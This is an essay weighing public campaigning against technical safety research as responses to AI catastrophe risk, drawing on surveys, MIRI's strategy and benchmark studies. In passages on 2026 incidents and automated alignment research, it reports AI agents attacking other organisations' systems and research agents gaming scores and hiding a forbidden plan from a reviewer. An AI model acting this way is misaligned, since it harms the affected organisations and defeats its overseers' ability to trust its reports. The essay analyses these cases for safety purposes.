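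If *N* people independently judge a harmful act and each has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, then even if none of them is selfish or biased, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five people who each have a 20 per cent chance of error, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

Groups can reduce the danger by changing how they decide. The table is based on the assumption that each of the five is also 20 per cent likely to mistake a good act for a harmful one.

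| Who decides | Chance that the group does a harmful act | Chance that it misses a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 67% | 0.03% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 20% | 20% |
| A majority | 6% | 6% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

The last row shows why the curse isn't a general argument for inaction. When any member can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group misses good actions as often as it would otherwise have taken harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. An AI treaty that every major power had to ratify would have the same weakness.

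"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could each take or block an action alone should do so less often. The simplest way to follow this principle is to share evidence and arguments first. That may fail to produce agreement, and it is dangerous when the evidence is itself the information that someone might wrongly publish. A person can also correct her own estimate by asking how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably than she does. In the paper's model, where true values and errors vary equally, two people who want the best joint result should each act only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

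Alternatively, she can keep her opinion but defer to the group when she acts, by following existing laws, calling a vote or imagining how one would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They approved guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. But it isn't always obvious who should vote. If only people able to take the action vote, this leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among companies building advanced AI would have this bias.

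The curse is weaker when people's errors are correlated, since five people who always make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. It may also do some good where strong pressure already keeps people from acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have improved history overall. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that scientists today are under less pressure to conform than they were before the Enlightenment.

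The curse matters most when one person's action can produce the whole effect and is hard to undo. It gives the engineer a strong reason to consult others before publishing a method that could make AI systems more dangerous. It gives her a weaker reason to avoid spending three years on safety research or campaigning, because many people already do both and she would add only a little. Still, the people who choose such work tend to be those who think most highly of it, so she should lower her estimate of its value somewhat if well-informed people have considered the same work and decided against it.

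### Whether inaction is neutral

Several of these arguments treat doing nothing as a neutral starting point. DiGiovanni grants that cluelessness doesn't support this. Greaves and colleagues accept a "do nothing" baseline only for the sake of argument, and St Jules thinks a consequentialist has no reason to give any option this special status.

The worst-case rule depends heavily on the baseline. In each row below, the engineer's options are compared with a different baseline, and each entry is the worst result across the three situations.

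| Baseline | Do nothing | Communicate | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Communicate | −8 | 0 | −10 |
| Technical work | −6 | −5 | 0 |
| An option chosen at random | −2.33 | −3 | −4 |

In the first three rows the baseline wins, because an option cannot be worse than itself and each alternative is worse than the baseline in at least one situation. The same reasoning that keeps the engineer in her ordinary career would keep her in safety research if she already did that and regarded it as her baseline. The last row uses a baseline that St Jules suggests to avoid this favouritism. Doing nothing wins there too, so caution can favour inaction even when inaction isn't assumed to be neutral, but the margin is small and depends on the invented numbers.

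Other people also continue to act whatever she decides, which can be a good reason to leave the matter to them. Greaves and colleagues imagine a pond with room for only one rescuer, where Jacinta jumps in to save a drowning child before Abdullah, the better rescuer, can. If someone more capable would take the engineer's place, she should let them. But if the people with the most doubts about safety work all stay out of it, they leave it to those with the fewest, and they don't stop anyone from building more powerful AI.

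Her ordinary career may not be neutral either. If her employer sells tools to AI developers, her work there may already be bringing the danger closer.

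## The case for public communication

In the engineer's table, communication has both the best entry, +8 millionths in Situation B, and the worst, −6 millionths in Situation C. Its supporters expect a message to change what people believe about the danger, and some of those people to care enough to vote, donate or protest. Politicians would then make the danger a priority. Governments would pass rules, or companies would change their plans because they expect rules or bad publicity. Supporters expect those changes to make a catastrophe less likely.

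The early stages determine the size of a campaign's effect, and the last stage determines whether that effect is good. Suppose the engineer is sure she is in either B or C. Communication has a positive expected value if her credence in B is above 6/14, or about 43 per cent. If she became twice as persuasive, the entries would double to +16 and −12, but the threshold would stay the same. She can therefore learn from experiments on persuasion whether a campaign would waste her time, but not whether it would do good.

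### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make such an AI pursue the goals people intend.

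In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, for two reasons. First, its leaders had concluded that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed, and that the field as a whole was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. Second, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* in March 2023 was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It admits that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but thinks every other plan it knows of is even less likely to work.

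This argument doesn't fit any column of the engineer's table. MIRI thinks that safety methods are missing, as in Situation A, but that researchers can't develop them unless governments first give them more time. In that situation, communication might do a great deal of good and technical work almost none. The case for MIRI's strategy therefore depends on its pessimism about alignment research, and is much weaker for someone who expects that research to succeed.

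In May 2024, MIRI published a separate communications strategy for reaching governments. Its main audience is policymakers and their advisers, but it also addresses the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It declined, arguing that other groups already offer a diluted message, that people notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could justify a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. At the time, it left protests to others. By 2026, its president, Nate Soares, was touring with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March.

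The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Another speaker was Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about existential risks, makes the more practical argument that many people who couldn't do alignment research can write articles or give talks. It also argues that beginners have room to experiment, because years of books, films and talks about AI risk changed so little that a first article is unlikely to do harm. The Observatory concedes that the same evidence suggests a first article is unlikely to achieve much either.

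Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter on the post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. That loss would be small if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, but it could be serious in Situation A, because a campaign that describes research as hopeless would drive away the people who could have supplied the missing methods.

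### What messages do to beliefs

People change their estimates of the risk after hearing the argument for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk that Soares gave at Harvard, followed by a conversation in which Kestin raised objections. It compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

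This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people answered minutes after hearing one of the study's two authors speak. Even before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They tested a common complaint about campaigns like MIRI's, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Each participant saw either five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real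 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content rather than tone.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe in every group. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

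So individuals can worry about both, at least just after reading a few headlines. But critics may be concerned that extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time. A survey of individual concern can't show whether that happens.

### From worry to political action

Getting people to act is harder. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced fictitious statement by a politician about automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. The statements were about jobs and the economy, not extinction. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign one of three petitions.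 The table shows how the statements changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people want more from politicians without making them more willing to act themselves. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. When the researchers followed up with 2,991 of the participants two months later, they could no longer detect any effect on policy preferences. This discussion paper has not been peer reviewed, and a real campaign would repeat its message many times, but the results are a reason not to treat an immediate change of opinion as a lasting political gain. In the forum post *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson argues for public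 outreach and reports that 56 per cent of the people in his pilot study became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. That figure relies on people's own accounts of how their views had changed, and Battiston and colleagues' results suggest discounting it heavily.

Another worry is polarisation, since a cause tied to one party suffers whenever that party loses. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements reduced polarisation in most of their sample. Each statement mainly shifted the views of people who initially held the opposite opinion, and the balanced petition became more popular among people willing to sign something. But the statements increased polarisation among some groups, including people over 65 and those whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

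Existential risk, which worries the engineer most, may also be the hardest topic to use to persuade the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked those most and least likely to make them act, for instance by contacting a representative. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last. The four researchers, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that nobody has experienced. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place could still move some people. It also relies on people's guesses about what would move them.

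According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60 per cent of people in various polls already say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people in their own five-country survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If this is right, another message that AI is dangerous would mostly tell people what they already believe. Comparing AI with other dangers can also put people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some respondents objected that AI was nowhere near as serious as either, though they might still support precautions.

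Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to make AI a higher political priority, and expect that to lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, fears that a movement built this way would drop existential risk and use its influence for things like a moratorium on data centres. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what goes into the law. The engineer therefore faces a trade-off between stages, because a campaign about jobs may win more support from voters, but a law about jobs might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

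### From political priority to rules

Campaigners often cite the movements against nuclear weapons. *Effective AI Outreach* credits them with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Both treaties followed years of protest, but the first also came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and the second came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. The movements probably helped, but these two cases can't show how much because both treaties have other obvious possible causes.

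Trippenbach and colleagues cite broader evidence from a study that credits nearly 300 interest groups with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945. The study shows that organised pressure can work, but not how often, because it leaves out the groups that tried and failed. They also cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials, institutions and lobbyists largely decide the outcome. That makes public attention more valuable where an industry is rich and well organised.

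The AI industry campaigns too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. Its messages may be as effective as the engineer's. In Battiston and colleagues' study, reading the optimistic statement made participants less likely to want intervention. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which favourable messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. If a public campaign provokes a larger one in reply, the engineer could end up making regulation less popular.

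Even a successful campaign might not reduce the risk. The resulting rule can target the wrong systems, or require safety methods that don't exist yet, in which case its effect depends on technical work to develop them.

### Warnings that helped to create the danger

Warnings about AI influenced some of the people who went on to build it. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Sam Altman, a co-founder and now chief executive, has provided more direct evidence. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public during Musk's lawsuit against the company, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone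 else to accelerate AI, by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021 people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

It is fairly certain that the warnings contributed to these decisions, although Altman may have enjoyed giving a critic this sort of credit. They probably also brought advanced AI closer, but this is less certain because Google and others were already investing in the field, and somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, perhaps a few years later. It is much harder to say whether the warnings raised the risk of catastrophe, because they also led people to take up safety research, and nobody knows how cautious the companies that would otherwise have led the field would have been.

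Altman's email also shows how a warning can backfire even when people understand it. He accepted that AI was dangerous, didn't believe that anyone could stop it, and concluded that the right people should build it first. A campaign that offers a believable way to stop, such as an agreement between governments, is less likely to prompt that response. The early warnings reached people who could start a company but hadn't yet. Today's investors already know that AI is powerful, so they would learn little from another article.

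Governments may respond differently to warnings about AI. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 per cent called it important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of AI as a race. People who see AI this way could take "AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons" as a reason to get it before China does.

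But when Change Research asked voters to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll that a coalition of creative organisations commissioned to support its own campaign. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also describes concern about AI as bipartisan. All these polls record what people already think, so they don't show how a warning about extinction would affect people's desire to win.

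### Al-Qaeda's memo

The clearest case of a warning that gave someone an idea involves biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's closest associate, wrote a memo proposing that al-Qaeda look into chemical and biological weapons. He explained that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that held the memo, and he described its contents in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

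The evidence that public warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons is unusually good, because Zawahiri explained his own motives in a private memo. The memo doesn't show that the warnings did more harm than good. Al-Qaeda's programme never led to a biological attack, and public concern also helped to fund vaccines, surveillance and controls on dangerous materials. The claim that caught Zawahiri's attention was that such weapons were easy to make. Someone who warns about engineered pandemics can usually explain why they would be terrible, and why laboratories need better security, without publicising how little skill an attacker would need.

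The lesson applies only partly to AI. A small group can't train a leading AI model in secret, so most malicious readers can't act on a warning about superintelligence. But a warning that existing models help with cyberattacks is closer to what caught al-Qaeda's attention.

### Violence by individuals

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, police found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

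If the accusation is true, ideas about extinction very probably influenced the choice of target. We don't know whether he would have attacked someone else without them, and one case can't show how often warnings have this effect. Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the same house. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings haven't led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but climate campaigners rarely claim that a handful of named people may kill everyone within a few years.

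Campaigners can at least control their own language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement, parted with its new head of public engagement after just over two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. A violent attack would harm its victims and could also discredit the cause with the officials a campaign needs to persuade.

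### Who moved the companies in 2026

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies endorsed the idea of slowing down. Campaigners might claim the credit, and the timing gives them some support. On 9 July Axios' *First look* (2026) described a new essay that called on the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, added that companies should be open about everything except their models' numerical weights, so that outsiders could check their work. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also appeared that month.

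On 16 July, a week after the essay, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI then found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

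*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal whatever its rivals did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

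The incidents explain the timing better than the campaign does. Campaigners had been asking for a slowdown for years, but OpenAI paused some of its training only after its own agents had attacked another company. Amodei's title resembles that of the July letter, which suggests that company leaders and the letter's supporters were discussing the same idea, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. The companies also had their own reasons. A leading company might welcome a slower race that protects its position, or make voluntary promises hoping to avoid stricter laws.

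Yet the campaign may have affected what people did once the incidents alarmed them. In 2024 MIRI argued that even if policymakers weren't yet receptive, campaigners could lay groundwork for use after "a major, but not existential, AI related disaster". An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Each entry is the probability that a company makes a pledge like Altman's.

| | No incidents | Incidents |
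|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 5% | 30% |
| Campaign | 10% | 60% |

With both causes present, removing the campaign would lower the probability by 30 percentage points, and removing the incidents would lower it by 50. These add up to 80, but the two causes together raised the probability by only 55 points, from 5 to 60, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the pledge each caused. The engineer, however, has to choose before she knows whether there will be an incident. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of one, the campaign adds an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30, or 17.5 points. If she is sure there will be none, it adds 5. On these numbers, most of the value of campaigning comes from being ready for an incident, but nobody can observe the top right-hand cell, the world in which the agents attacked Hugging Face and no one had ever campaigned. The 17.5 points are also the effect of the whole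 campaign, of which she would be a small part.

The companies also agreed to much less than campaigners wanted. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors resemble the outside checks that Kokotajlo had asked for in July, but the accord includes no verified slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Politicians are now paying attention, and on 5 October the New York City Council questioned company representatives and former employees about the risks. But NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so no court can stop a company that carries on after an auditor finds a danger.

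## The case for direct technical work

Auditors and laws can stop a company from using a dangerous AI system, but making the system safe takes a technical method that somebody has to invent. For the engineer's research to lower the risk of catastrophe, four things must happen. She or her colleagues must find a method, such as a way of detecting that a model is deceiving its users. The method must work on the systems that could cause a catastrophe, which may be far more capable than the ones she tested. The developers of those systems must adopt it. Finally, the benefit must be larger than any capability spillover, which is the harm the research does by speeding up AI development or making developers bolder.

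Spillover can happen even when an earlier step fails. A method that makes today's AI systems more useful can speed up development and still fail later on dangerous systems. Suppose each of the first three steps has an even chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, so the method has a one-in-eight chance of protecting people. If it lowers the risk by 16 millionths when it works, the expected reduction is 2 millionths. If faster development raises the risk by 3 millionths whether or not the method works, the research increases the risk by 1 millionth on average.

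In the three-option example, technical work is best in Situation A, where developers want methods that don't exist yet. If the engineer were sure she was in either A or B, technical work would have a positive expected value whenever her credence in A was above 25 per cent, but it would beat communication only above two thirds.

### Methods that researchers can test

Supporters of technical work have often considered it the safe choice. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) calls AI safety research "unlikely to backfire" and robustly positive, meaning very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios. He also warns that an action that seems helpful can turn out to be harmful because of a single overlooked crucial consideration. Capability spillover, in which safety research also advances AI capabilities, could be such a consideration.

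McAleese's figures give a rough idea of how much spillover the research could cause before it did harm. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. In his model, hastening superintelligence by a year adds about one point of risk from AI, because researchers lose a year of work. A year of research by the whole field would therefore be worthwhile if it hastened superintelligence by less than a year. But if the field had 1,000 equally productive people, each would reduce the risk by a thousandth of a point a year, and hastening superintelligence by about nine hours, a change too small to measure, would cancel that reduction.

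Researchers can test whether a method changes how a model behaves. They can train one copy of a model with a new method and another without it, count how often each deceives people, and publish the method so others can repeat the test.

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of a user's mistaken beliefs, and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model in runs of about 30 minutes. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.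 Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark to get more than zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing usually helped in simulated conversations too, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best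 of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent for alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen was in its fellowship programme, so independent researchers should repeat these tests. If the results hold up, the engineer could add little by proposing routine fixes for problems that already have good benchmarks. She might do more good by finding dangerous behaviour that nobody can measure yet, or by checking the agents' work. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In most of these cases the agent re-ran an unchanged model, hoping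 to get a better score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last when a model is then trained extensively on other tasks. They also warn that some failures may appear only in more capable systems, or only after days of work, and that alignment may then progress more slowly than capability. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that no simple test can check. Even if the AIs doing this research aren't trying to sabotage it, their results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither they nor humans notice, leading developers to release a dangerous system they believe is safe. Researchers can therefore get good evidence about behaviour they know how to provoke and score, but catastrophe may come from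 behaviour they don't know how to test.

The other main argument for technical work is that some dangers will remain until somebody finds a way to remove them. A temporary halt to AI development gives researchers more time, but helps much less if nobody uses that time for research. Without a way to remove the danger, a government that wants to avoid it can only forbid the most powerful systems for as long as anyone can build them. Even someone who thinks public pressure is urgent therefore has a reason to want technical work done, unless she believes a permanent ban is possible or the research is hopeless.

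### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of alleged spillover. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual version, if two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A one-point lead gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

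Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets developers train for qualities that nobody can fully describe in rules, such as helpfulness. It also makes a model more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, hoped it would be a first step towards aligning much more powerful systems. In the simplest plausible strategies he could see, people judge an AI's actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

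In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would at best have postponed progress, since people would have underestimated what AI systems could do and change would have come faster once they realised their mistake.

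A commenter on the post's LessWrong page found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which they attributed mostly to RLHF. They guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. They also called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, which is an exaggeration, since OpenAI had also improved the underlying model and trained it on example conversations. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy doubted that the early safety research had mattered much to ChatGPT, arguing that John Schulman, whose team built it, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.

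RLHF probably helped ChatGPT succeed, but it is much less certain that the early safety research brought that success forward by much. If another team would have developed RLHF six months later, the early work hastened the boom by at most about six months, and it also gave alignment researchers the method sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Christiano had worked on something else, so the size of the spillover, and whether it did more good than harm, are matters of judgement. Christiano himself rejects the assumption that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

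Better safety methods can also make developers bolder. Suppose a company will release a system only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent. It holds back a system that it considers 3 per cent likely to cause one. A new method then lowers the figure to 0.9 per cent, and the company releases the system. The method has made the system safer, but the public now faces a risk of 0.9 per cent instead of none. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same method would have lowered the risk by 2.1 percentage points. To judge a safety method, the engineer has to know what developers would do without it.

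### When safety scores measure general ability

A safety benchmark can also mislead people about which research is worth doing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on well-known safety benchmarks followed models' general ability. They combined results from a dozen capability tests into one score for each model, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They then compared how this score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

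| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | +33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
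| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5 per cent, so the first three benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

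If more capable models solve a problem anyway, the engineer will add little by working on it, and her work is more likely to improve capability in general. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as those in the last two rows. But a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular safety method does to a particular model. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across chat models, but researchers can still use it to compare two ways of correcting one model's confidence.

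Detecting spillover requires comparing a model's general ability before and after applying the safety method. Chen and colleagues made this comparison, but only to reject methods that made the model less capable, so a method that made it more capable would have passed.

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later studies have more mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Its results support part of the earlier criticism. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

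A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can also depend on how the benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of an AI agent's actions. Scores that gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the correlation was 0.16 for scores based only on how many safe records the model correctly called safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on the benchmark's headline measure and beaten five of 21 real models. Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another safety benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested 18. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so some of their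 correlations may also depend on which models they chose.

Safety training can still make AI agents safer in ways that greater capability doesn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would have predicted. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Agents also often take actions they recognise as unsafe. These are good problems for the engineer to work on, because better models alone may not solve them. But in several tests, instructing an agent to be careful reduced its unsafe actions by only 5 to 10 per cent, so she would need stronger methods.

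### The climber and the chalk

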